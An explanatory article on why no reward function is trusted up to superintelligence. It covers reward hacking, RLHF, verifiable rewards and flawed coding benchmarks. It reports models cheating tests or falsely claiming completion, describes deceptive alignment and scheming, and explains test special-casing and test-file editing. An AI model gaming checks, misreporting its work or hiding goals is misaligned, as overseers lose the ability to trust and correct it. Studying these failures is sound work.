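# Rewarding AI Behaviour That People Cannot Check: Why No Reward Function Is Yet Trusted up to Superintelligence

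## What a reward function is asked to do

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by scoring what they do. The system attempts a task, a program or a person gives the attempt a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. The rule that assigns the numbers is called the reward function. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reinforcement learning to turn a general text predictor into a system that answers questions helpfully, writes software and solves mathematical problems.

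A reward function is easy to write when success is easy to recognise. A chess program, for example, can learn from who won. Much of the work people want from AI has no such signal, and some of it is so difficult that a competent person reading the result cannot tell a good one from one that only looks good. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have argued for about a decade that this limits the use of reward functions. A reward function that works for today's systems may fail for more capable ones, and nobody has shown how to write one that would remain reliable up to superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The case against such a reward function is an argument in several steps, some much better supported than others, and no theorem rules one out.

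### How a score trains a policy

The system being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) formally defines a policy as a function that maps the history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. Training changes those probabilities. For example, a policy that gives a particular answer one time in ten can come to give it nine times in ten.

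In each round of training, the policy makes several attempts at a task, and a judge scores each one. The judge may be a program, a neural network, a person, or a person with AI help. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, and the next round begins.

A reward function gives each result y a score R(y), and training changes the policy to raise the average score of the results it produces. The true quality of a result, Q(y), is how good it is by the standard people would apply if they knew all the relevant facts. Training does not use Q, but the developers hope that R tracks it. A score that stands in for true quality in this way is called a proxy reward.

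An imperfect proxy can do more damage on harder tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained policy makes 100 attempts at a task and a judge approves or rejects each one. The judge approves 20 good results and 5 bad ones, and rightly rejects the other 75. Suppose also that training makes approved results more common, keeping the ratio of good to bad among them fixed, until the judge approves everything. The approval rate rises from 25% to 100%, and 20 of every 100 results are now bad. On a harder task, the untrained policy might produce only 1 good result in 100, while the judge still approves 5 bad ones. Training again ends with 100% approval, but about 83 of every 100 results are now bad. The share is higher because there were fewer good results to reinforce, not because the judge was more careless (it approved 5 of 99 bad results, compared with 5 of 80 on the easier task).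 In real training the ratio would not stay fixed, since a changing policy also finds new kinds of answer, and some of those may get past the judge more easily than anything it tried at first.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in ways that the people who set the score did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. If they reward it for using bleach because heavy bleach use goes with good cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A false approval can also occur without a hack, when a judge overlooks an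 honest mistake. Training reinforces both hacks and overlooked mistakes.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an Atari experiment from earlier work in which R rose while Q fell. The researchers trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts a judge's scores, then froze it and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The policy's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. The researchers could see the fall because Atari games keep their own score. On a task without an independent score, they would have seen only the reward model's score rising.

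A policy's capability level is how able it is compared with its judge, ranging from weaker than the judge to far beyond any human. A chess beginner judged by a grandmaster has a low capability level, and an expert whose work a layman has to approve has a high one.

### Three tasks

Sorting a list is the simplest case. A short program can check the result by comparing each item with the next and confirming that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Both tests are necessary, because a program that checked only the order would accept an empty list. A bug-free program that runs both tests never accepts an incorrect result, however capable the policy is.

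Rewriting a large program in another language is harder to judge. Suppose a bank wants several million lines of old code rewritten in a modern language. True quality means the new program does what the old one did in every situation that anyone depends on, opens no security holes, and can be maintained by engineers. Tests cover only some of those situations, and a person can read only some of the code. Jan Leike (2023) used a similar example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He said that people will find it very difficult to evaluate an entire code base written by a language model, because it may contain many subtle bugs and people are not good at finding them. He added that a suspected bug is far easier to check once somebody has pointed to the line.

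The remaining task is to assess whether the next AI model is safe to deploy. An AI developer might have its current model run the experiments, gather the evidence and write the assessment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the product as a calibrated estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers must infer it from honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of the network's internal activity, and then decide how much weight to give each. The pieces of evidence also share assumptions and methods, so ten reassuring studies that rely on the same mistaken assumption may provide little more evidence than one. The paper calls such work a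 hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear evaluation criteria and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

The developer also cannot just wait and see. Griffin (2026) points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that a benchmark eventually shows whether an idea for making models more capable works, but the decisive test of a safety assessment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the result. If the judge misses a bug in the bank's program, the bug will at least cause a failure that engineers can trace and repair.

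### The argument in five steps

The case against trusting a reward function at ever higher capability levels runs as follows.

1. Training raises the score, not true quality.
2. The score can be no better than the judge.
3. For some valuable work, no available judge can tell good results from bad.
4. Stronger policies do more of that work, and they find more of the judge's errors.
5. So a score that serves at one capability level gives no assurance at the next.

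Premise 1 is conceptual because it follows from the procedure, which uses the score, R, but not true quality, Q. The premise leaves open whether Q rises with R. It often does, which is why people use the method.

Premise 2 is also conceptual, and close to a definition. The judge is whatever produces the score, so the judge's mistakes are mistakes in the score. The premise is compatible with the success of either of two serious research programmes. In one, people try to improve the judge, for instance by giving it help from other AI systems. In the other, they hope that a policy trained on flawed scores will learn the intention behind them and perform better than the flaws would lead one to expect.

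Premise 3 is empirical, and it depends mostly on the word "available". Bowkis and colleagues support it with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. The example shows how long experts can be wrong, but they did find their mistake eventually, because they could run experiments and argue over the results. A training procedure needs a judgement immediately, and the experiment that could correct a mistaken safety assessment would be too dangerous to run.

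Premise 3 is compatible with a short proof by Leike and colleagues that a correct reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the system behaves as intended. If H is not empty, define a function that rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Any policy that is optimal under this reward function stays within H. The proof is sound, but it assumes that someone can decide whether a given history belongs to H, and the safety assessment has no such judge. So the dispute is over whether people can write or learn such a function and have grounds to trust it.

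Premise 4 is also empirical and contains two claims. The first, that stronger policies take on harder work, is hardly in doubt. The second, that they find more of the judge's errors, was a prediction when Amodei and colleagues made it in 2016. They reasoned by analogy with software, where larger programs have more bugs, that a more complex agent with more strategies available is more likely to have one that games the score. Bowkis and colleagues cite recent figures from the developers' own reports. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 attempts to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. These tasks are an extreme case because cheating is the only way to pass, and here the developers knew the right answer and caught the behaviour. The figures show that capable models will cheat when honest work cannot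 succeed, but not that cheating grows with capability.

However, a more capable agent might behave better because it is more competent at avoiding unsafe states, as Leike and colleagues acknowledged in 2018. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports a similar pattern at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic measures alignment with an auditing agent, an AI system that tries to get another model to misbehave, while a separate model grades the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, behaved markedly better than the models from May 2025. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. It covers behaviour that another model can recognise as bad, so it is weak evidence about errors that no judge recognises.

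Step 5 is a modest inference, because "gives no assurance" is a weaker claim than "will fail". Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 for something nearer the stronger claim, and others discuss the issue as robustness to scale. The inference also assumes that the judge falls behind the policy. If judges improved as fast as policies, a developer could carry trust forward from one model to the next, and much of the research on supervising AI aims for this.

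### From costly judgement to missing judgement

The problem was milder in its 2016 form. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents in machine learning by where the design had gone wrong. In some, such as reward hacking, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. In others, the designer had a sound way of evaluating the system, such as asking a person, but could not use it often enough. Their example is how happy a user would be with a cleaning robot's work after examining it in detail for a few hours. No one can spend those hours on every training attempt, so training relies on signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. Under the name "scalable oversight", they proposed letting the robot see the true reward on a small fraction of its attempts and learn from these which of the quicker signs to trust.

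That remedy assumes that a few hours of inspection give the right answer. They probably do when someone is checking whether an office is clean. In the same time, a reviewer might find some of the bugs in the bank's program, but a careful reviewer could spend months on the safety assessment and still be confidently wrong.

Two years later, Leike and colleagues took on tasks of this harder sort in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback and then training the policy on the reward model. They assumed that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They also named cases in which an unaided person cannot evaluate the outcome directly. Machine code is too technical, a corporate network is too complex, and the internal activity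 of a neural network has too many dimensions. The effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem may appear only much later. For such cases, they suggested that AI systems trained on simpler tasks should help the user evaluate outcomes. They described gaming of the reward model as "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach.

### Leike's picture of the gap

Leike, who went on to co-lead a team at OpenAI on aligning superintelligence and later moved to Anthropic, uses a diagram of the problem in his talks. The 2023 version plots the difficulty of tasks against AI progress. One line shows the tasks that AI can do, and it rises steadily as AI improves. Another shows the tasks that people can reliably evaluate, and it barely rises. Leike's essay *What is the alignment problem?* explains that progress in AI does not change the range of tasks that humans understand. People can supervise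 what AI does until the two lines cross. After that, AI can do a growing range of tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate.

Leike expects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to start failing around that crossing. As he explained to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in RLHF people compare several samples of a model's output, and their preferences become the training signal. When OpenAI announced his team, it likewise said that its own methods rely on human supervision and that humans will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves (quoted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*).

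The picture is a sketch with no units on its axes, and nobody has measured where the lines cross. It also puts every task on a single scale of difficulty, although some tasks are very hard to do and very easy to check. Sorting, for example, would stay below the human line however long the list was. The human line is drawn flat on an assumption about unaided people, and in most of his own research Leike tries to bend it upwards with AI assistance.

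In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) reduces the judge's problem to yes-or-no questions that have an answer nobody has available, such as whether a statement is true or whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. At the time, people hired to rate chatbot answers could usually tell good from bad, so he did not yet count them as weak supervisors. In January 2026 he still thought that alignment research was "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. He also reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025.

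He is nonetheless optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues that people need not supervise a superintelligence themselves. They need only build a model as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they can still read, and trust it enough to let it take over. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that being able to read such research means being able to judge it. They argue that alignment research is full of tasks like the safety assessment, and that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The disagreement here is about premise 3: whether experts can judge work in their own field, done at about their own level, when no experiment will correct them in time. The aether is a precedent that counts against the optimists, though physicists were not using AI systems to look for errors in each other's work.

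### The right score and the right goal

The discussion so far concerns whether the score is right, which is a separate question from whether a policy trained on a right score learns the right goal. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) groups most failures under reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, which roughly match these two questions. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy learns a goal that fits the score during training but departs from it elsewhere. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise treats the exploitation of human fallibility for reward separately from the misaligned goals that a network may learn to represent internally.

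Even a policy that scores perfectly can cause problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes a reward-result gap, the difference between the reward that developers supply and the one that the trained policy seems to be pursuing. This gap can open for mundane reasons, such as the policy never exploring the better behaviour or training stalling early. A more alarming possibility is deceptive alignment, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes for an agent with its own goal G and a training reward R. The agent works out that training will alter G unless it scores well on R, so it scores well on R during training and pursues G after deployment. Some researchers object more broadly that policies do not generally learn to pursue reward.

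The five steps do not depend on which goal a policy has learned. A policy whose only goal was a high score, and which achieved it, would still produce bad work wherever the judge approved bad work. However, a developer who tries to find out which goal a policy has learned is attempting the third task, the safety assessment, which also needs a judge.

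## Sort the tasks by whether their results can be checked

Premise 3 is that for some valuable work, no available judge can tell good results from bad. A developer writing a reward function therefore has to find out whether the task is of this kind. In most cases, the developer can do this by answering five questions before training starts.

### Five questions about a task

A task has a clear criterion if competent people who know all the facts would agree on whether a result meets it. The sorting task has a clear criterion. The criterion for the bank's rewrite is mostly clear, since the new program should behave as the old one did, and engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Security and ease of maintenance are less definite. The safety assessment has a criterion that is clear in principle but of little use in practice. If the assessment puts the probability of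 scheming at 2% and the model turns out to be scheming, 2% may still have been a reasonable estimate. Only a long series of assessments can show whether such estimates are calibrated, and each new model adds just one.

Tasks differ in whether a check can miss a defect. The sorting check covers every item, so it finds any that is misplaced. A check of the bank's program could miss an error that affects only joint accounts opened on 29 February. A check of the safety assessment could miss a flawed assumption that all the experiments share, or a problem that would show up only in an experiment nobody thought of running.

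Tasks differ in how long their outcomes take to appear. A badly sorted list is visible at once. A mistake in how a bank calculates year-end interest won't show until the end of the year, and a security hole may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. A scheming model might behave well until it had an opportunity worth taking, so even years of good behaviour would leave some doubt. An outcome that appears after training ends cannot guide that training, although the judge may learn something from it for next time.

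Tasks also differ in whether people can undo a failure. They can sort the list again. The bank can go back to its old program and reverse wrong payments, though it cannot recall leaked customer data. People may be unable to recall a misaligned superintelligence. Whether a failure can be undone determines whether a bad judge gets the chance to improve, though it does not change how hard the result is to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that repeated testing has corrected errors well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are hard to verify with confidence.

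Some producers gain by hiding defects, such as a contractor whose client pays on acceptance. A policy in training is in much the same position, even if it has no intent to deceive. If output with a defect that the judge misses is easier to produce than clean output, the policy may come to produce the defective kind routinely. In the bank's rewrite, the policy might write code that handles the test cases and little else. A scheming model that wrote the safety assessment would have its own reason to mislead, but Bowkis and colleagues set that case aside and argue that serious errors could go unnoticed even without scheming.

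If the criterion is clear and defects can't be hidden, a program can do the scoring and the other answers hardly matter. If defects can be hidden but the outcome arrives soon and failures do little harm, the developer can score the outcome, for instance by running a new factory schedule for a week and counting what the factory produces. Otherwise the score has to depend on somebody's opinion of the result, and the fifth answer indicates how strongly training will exploit the flaws in that opinion. A program can score the sorting task. Tests can score only part of the bank's rewrite, and the safety assessment does badly on all five questions.

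*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) addresses the same problem by setting out three requirements for a good verifier. Its approvals must track the truth, running it must take far fewer resources than producing an answer, and a policy trained against it must not be able to earn reward systematically for false claims. Reddy M and Karmakar hold that such verifiers exist today only in formally grounded fields, and they list proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games. Including program execution is generous, because running a program shows only what it does on the inputs somebody chose, and those are a small part of what matters to the bank.

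### Checking a solution and finding one

Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example. The solver has to fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A program can check a filled-in grid in a few hundred small steps, by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains nine different digits and that the digits printed at the start are still in place. A solver who starts with 30 printed digits has 51 empty cells, which can be filled in 9⁵¹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, ways. Good methods rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every puzzle as the grid grows.

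Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing time they need, puts this problem in a class called NP. A family of yes-or-no questions is in NP if there is a fast checking program V that works as follows for every question x in the family:

the answer to x is yes ⟺ there is a short w for which V(x, w) accepts.

Here x is the printed puzzle, the question is whether it has a solution, and w is a filled-in grid. "Fast" and "short" mean that the running time of V and the length of w grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. A family of questions is in the class P if a fast program can answer them without being given any w. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the reverse is false (P ≠ NP), though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can quickly solve some problems whose solutions are quick to check.

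Modern cryptography relies on such a gap. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and publishes the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*).

### Why this does not cover "there is no flaw anywhere"

Sudoku also gives an example of a claim that is hard to check. Puzzle setters usually want a puzzle to have exactly one solution. A solved grid proves that there is at least one, but to show that there is only one, the setter has to rule out every other grid.

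The bank's question has the same form. It wants to know that no input makes the new program misbehave:

the answer to x is yes ⟺ for every short w, V(x, w) rejects.

Now x is the new program and w is a possible flaw, such as an input on which the new and old programs disagree. Running both on w shows whether they do. One flaw refutes the claim that the new program has none, but no single w can establish that claim. Families of questions like this form the class co-NP, and most computer scientists expect that some of them have no short evidence for a yes answer.

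Testing every input is rarely possible. A routine that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once, but somebody has to find it, and it requires an exact statement of what the program should do. The sorting check avoids this difficulty because it tests only whether each list was sorted correctly, not whether the program would sort every list correctly. The bank can do something similar for payments by running both programs side by side for a year. That would not reveal a security hole, because an attacker chooses an input that ordinary customers never send. Debate between AI systems could in theory help a fast judge decide whether any input makes a program fail.

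### The dispute over checking AI's work

Developers want to hand work to AI systems and check the results, so it matters how many tasks are, like sudoku, easier to check than to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, argued in 2022 that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people could not safely rely on checking the output of an AI system powerful enough to make a decisive difference to the world. Later that year John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued against the general principle. Leike agrees with Christiano, and his work on AI-assisted judges depends on evaluation being easier than generation.

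Wentworth's objection begins with complexity theory. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore show that checking is easier than finding for some of these problems, which is a much weaker claim than that checking is easier in general. His example outside NP is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

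The example is weaker than it looks, because it compares writing one program with judging all programs. Christiano replied that a client who asked for a program that stops could reject any program that did not obviously stop. Developers can do the same in training by giving unclear results a low score. Multiplication provides a better example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known method can quickly confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Here too the judge can ask for more, and if the producer hands over the primes, the check is easy. Wentworth responded that a producer working against the judge would look for results that seem obviously fine but are not. His argument is therefore strongest when the answer to the fifth question is yes, as it often is in reinforcement learning.

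Christiano also argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewing is easier only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.

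Recent experience in mathematics supports both of them. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in the proof of Theorem 17 in a 2023 paper he co-authored, in a section he had doubted for some time. As Christiano and Leike would expect, confirming an error was manageable once the AI had located it. However, the error in the 2023 paper had gone unidentified for three years after publication, despite his doubts. The papers in which the AI flagged nothing may also contain mistakes.

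A larger count suggests that such errors are common. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) compares counterexamples found in earlier and more recent mathematical preprints. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, about 64% had a counterexample to some claim as written. Most were small gaps or had a simple repair, but about 6% of the papers needed a central claim reworked. Of 137 papers from August and September, 39% had a counterexample and 1.5% needed a central claim reworked. Tim Gehrunger, who wrote the post, says that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain some of the fall. The 1.5% is only two papers, so it is weak evidence, but the earlier figures are harder to dismiss. Those errors were left by mathematicians who understood their own work better than most reviewers would.

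The other test case is software, where Wei's example is a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but is quick to check for whether it works properly. That is true of what a user can see, but an ordinary user cannot tell whether the site leaks passwords. Wentworth imagined a client who receives a large block of code from a contractor and wants to know that it does what was asked and has no security holes. Formal verification tools could help in principle, but in his view writing the exact specification they require is at least as much work as writing the code.

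Christiano answered that the client does not have to check alone, because another AI system can point out a security hole, which is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once pointed out. He had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick after someone pointed to it. He asked for an example of a real vulnerability that remained hard to confirm. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. That warning is fair in general but applies poorly to software, because anyone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by carrying out the attack. A critic who claims to have found a flaw in the safety assessment may have no comparable way to prove it.

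Engineers can confirm each flaw an AI system reports, repair it, and ask for another. But when the system reports no more flaws and they stop, they are relying on its claim that none remain, which they have not checked.

How much this matters depends on how many missed flaws people can tolerate. Christiano argued that delegation requires a meaningful chance of catching each problem. That seems right for fraud, since a fair chance of being caught deters people. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of work contains 20 flaws and a review catches each one independently with probability 90%. The review will catch about 18 of them on average, which is excellent for a research paper, but its chance of catching all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which is poor if any single flaw could be disastrous.

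The slogan that checking is easier than doing is therefore a poor guide for writing a reward function. Checking the bank's program is probably easier than writing it, but still too hard for a person to do reliably. The developer needs a judge who is right often enough for the purpose, and this doesn't follow from judging being easier than producing. Christiano's examples give good reason to expect AI reviewers to help with ordinary work. They are much weaker evidence that such reviewers would help in Yudkowsky's case, where the producer is far more capable than the judge and one mistake may be too many.

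### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and flawed judgement

Some tasks can be scored even though their criteria are unclear. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the right answer. On a fuzzy task, what makes an output good is harder to specify, and reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down an exact rule for what a bus looks like. People still judge it well, so their answers can serve as a score.

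The troublesome tasks are the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, such as the safety assessment. People misjudge these systematically, and adding judges who make the same mistakes does not help. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

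Crisp tasks often involve fuzzy decisions that are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues describe automated red teaming, in which an AI agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. A program can confirm that the code runs, but somebody still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret what the model did and present the findings. Reviewers can also miss defects in details they wouldn't think to inspect. In the paper's example, an agent saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

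A project can succeed on the parts that are easy to check and fail on the parts that are hard to check. Suppose AI agents did all the engineering for a research paper, so that the code ran and every experiment finished. The researchers who posed the question might still reject the paper because the experiments did not answer it. If they had already worked on the question, they would be unusually good judges of this. A developer who wants to score work on thousands of new research questions cannot count on having such a judge for each one.

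The volume of code makes the bank's rewrite even harder to check. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents wrote 50,000 lines of the new program a day. Someone reading one line a second for ten hours a day would get through only 36,000. No single person could read the code carefully as fast as the agents wrote it, so confidence in the rewrite would have to come mostly from running it, which would miss any flaws that didn't show up in tests or ordinary use.

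### Mathematics with and without a machine check

Mathematical proof is a standard example of a crisp task, but proofs can be hard to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, that reported progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

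About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Like the filled-in sudoku grid, a Lean proof can be checked completely even if finding it took enormous effort. A proof in ordinary prose leaves steps for the reader to fill in, and the reader has to become convinced that none of them fails. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

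Experts found some of the October manuscripts hard even to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. When the mathematician asked ChatGPT about the release, it described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. ChatGPT could be wrong about this, and finding out would require expert review, which the paper had not yet received.

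Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean check. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate the error rate. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems in all. Suppose that the model failed on about 3,700 of them, and that the selection process mistook 1 in 100 of those failures for a success. About 37 of the 372 published results, or one in ten, would then be wrong.

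A Lean check does not cover everything that makes a result good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds mathematical tests for AI, notes that the check is only as trustworthy as the translation of the problem into Lean. If the formal statement differs from what mathematicians meant, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Techno-Science points out that the check also does not establish that a result is new or worth having. Those judgements remain fuzzy, although mathematicians can take their time over them and correct mistakes.

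A developer can therefore move a task from one group to the other by asking for the result in a different form. An expert has to check a proof written in prose, but a computer can check a Lean proof of the same theorem, and a person only has to read the statement. This works only where people know how to write the claim formally. Reddy M and Karmakar observe that nobody has solved this for empirical claims such as "this drug target is promising", and the claim that a new model is not scheming is also empirical.

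## Use an automatic check where one exists

When a program can decide whether a result passes, a developer can use that program as the judge. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward, and training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit RLVR with substantial gains in mathematics and code. RLVR offers the best hope that a reward function will keep working as policies improve, so its failures are worth studying closely.

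### How a program scores an attempt

The developer first collects tasks that have an automatic check. A mathematics problem comes with its known answer, and a coding task comes with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In each round, the policy makes a group of attempts at a task, say eight, each with some reasoning followed by an answer or a piece of code. The checker compares the answer with the known one, or runs the tests on the code, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

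To turn the group's scores into changes in the policy, many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage raises the probability of the attempt and a negative one lowers it. If four of the eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one passes, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so a rare success changes the policy more than a common one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it penalises drift from an earlier reference model.

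An automatic judge of this kind saves a lot of human time. A round with 500 tasks and eight attempts at each needs 4,000 verdicts, which would take a person more than 650 hours at ten minutes apiece. The program is also consistent, and a confident tone or a flattering comment in the code doesn't affect its verdicts. Other scores that need no person are weaker. Some researchers reward a policy for being certain of its answer, or for giving the same answer in most of its attempts, but a policy can be certain of a wrong answer and repeat it. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

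RLVR still depends heavily on people, because someone has to supply the known answer or write the tests, and the check can cover only what that person thought to include. In mathematics, it usually covers the final answer and ignores the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out earns full marks. A blind guess on a yes-or-no question also earns full marks half the time.

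### Three programs that pass the same tests

Suppose the bank's new program needs a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are those divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. An engineer writes four tests, which check that the function returns yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for 2023 and 2025.

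Three programs pass the tests. The first applies the full leap-year rule. The second checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, which is an honest mistake. The third contains no leap-year rule and answers yes only for 2000 and 2024, which programmers call special-casing the tests. All three earn a reward of 1, so training does not favor the correct one. Special-casing takes no understanding of calendars, only knowledge of the tests, which a policy may get by opening the test file or guessing what an engineer would try.

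The engineer can make the check harder to game by drawing 20 fresh years at random from 1801 to 2200 for each attempt and comparing the program's answers with a trusted calendar. The special-casing program gives the wrong answer for 95 of those 400 years, so its chance of passing all 20 tests is about 0.4%. The program with the honest mistake is wrong only for 1900, 2100 and 2200, so it passes about 86% of the time. If the engineer draws the years from 1901 to 2099 instead, the tests will never catch this mistake, because the simplified rule is correct for every year in that range.

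Random tests are therefore good at catching crude cheats but often miss rare errors. They also need a trusted source of right answers. The bank can use its old program for most purposes, but a developer who asks for something new has to write down what the right answers would be.

A policy with access to the whole computer can also edit the test file, or make the program stop early in a way that the checker records as a pass. Once developers know about these exploits, they can block both by keeping the tests on a separate machine.

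### What the audits of coding tests found

Good checks are hard to write even with time and money, as professional benchmarks show. SWE-bench is a set of tasks from open-source software projects. The policy receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code, and must write a change that passes tests based on the project's own fix. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks meant to exclude unfair or impossible ones. AI companies then used it widely to compare models.

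OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the full 500, and the audit does not give an error rate for the other 362. According to The Decoder, the faulty tests usually either require implementation details that the task never mentioned or check functions that the description left out. OpenAI also found that several leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had memorised some of the original fixes.

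OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that recommendation as well within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. A software engineer quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had independently audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class name the original programmer had chosen, which a policy could only guess or remember.

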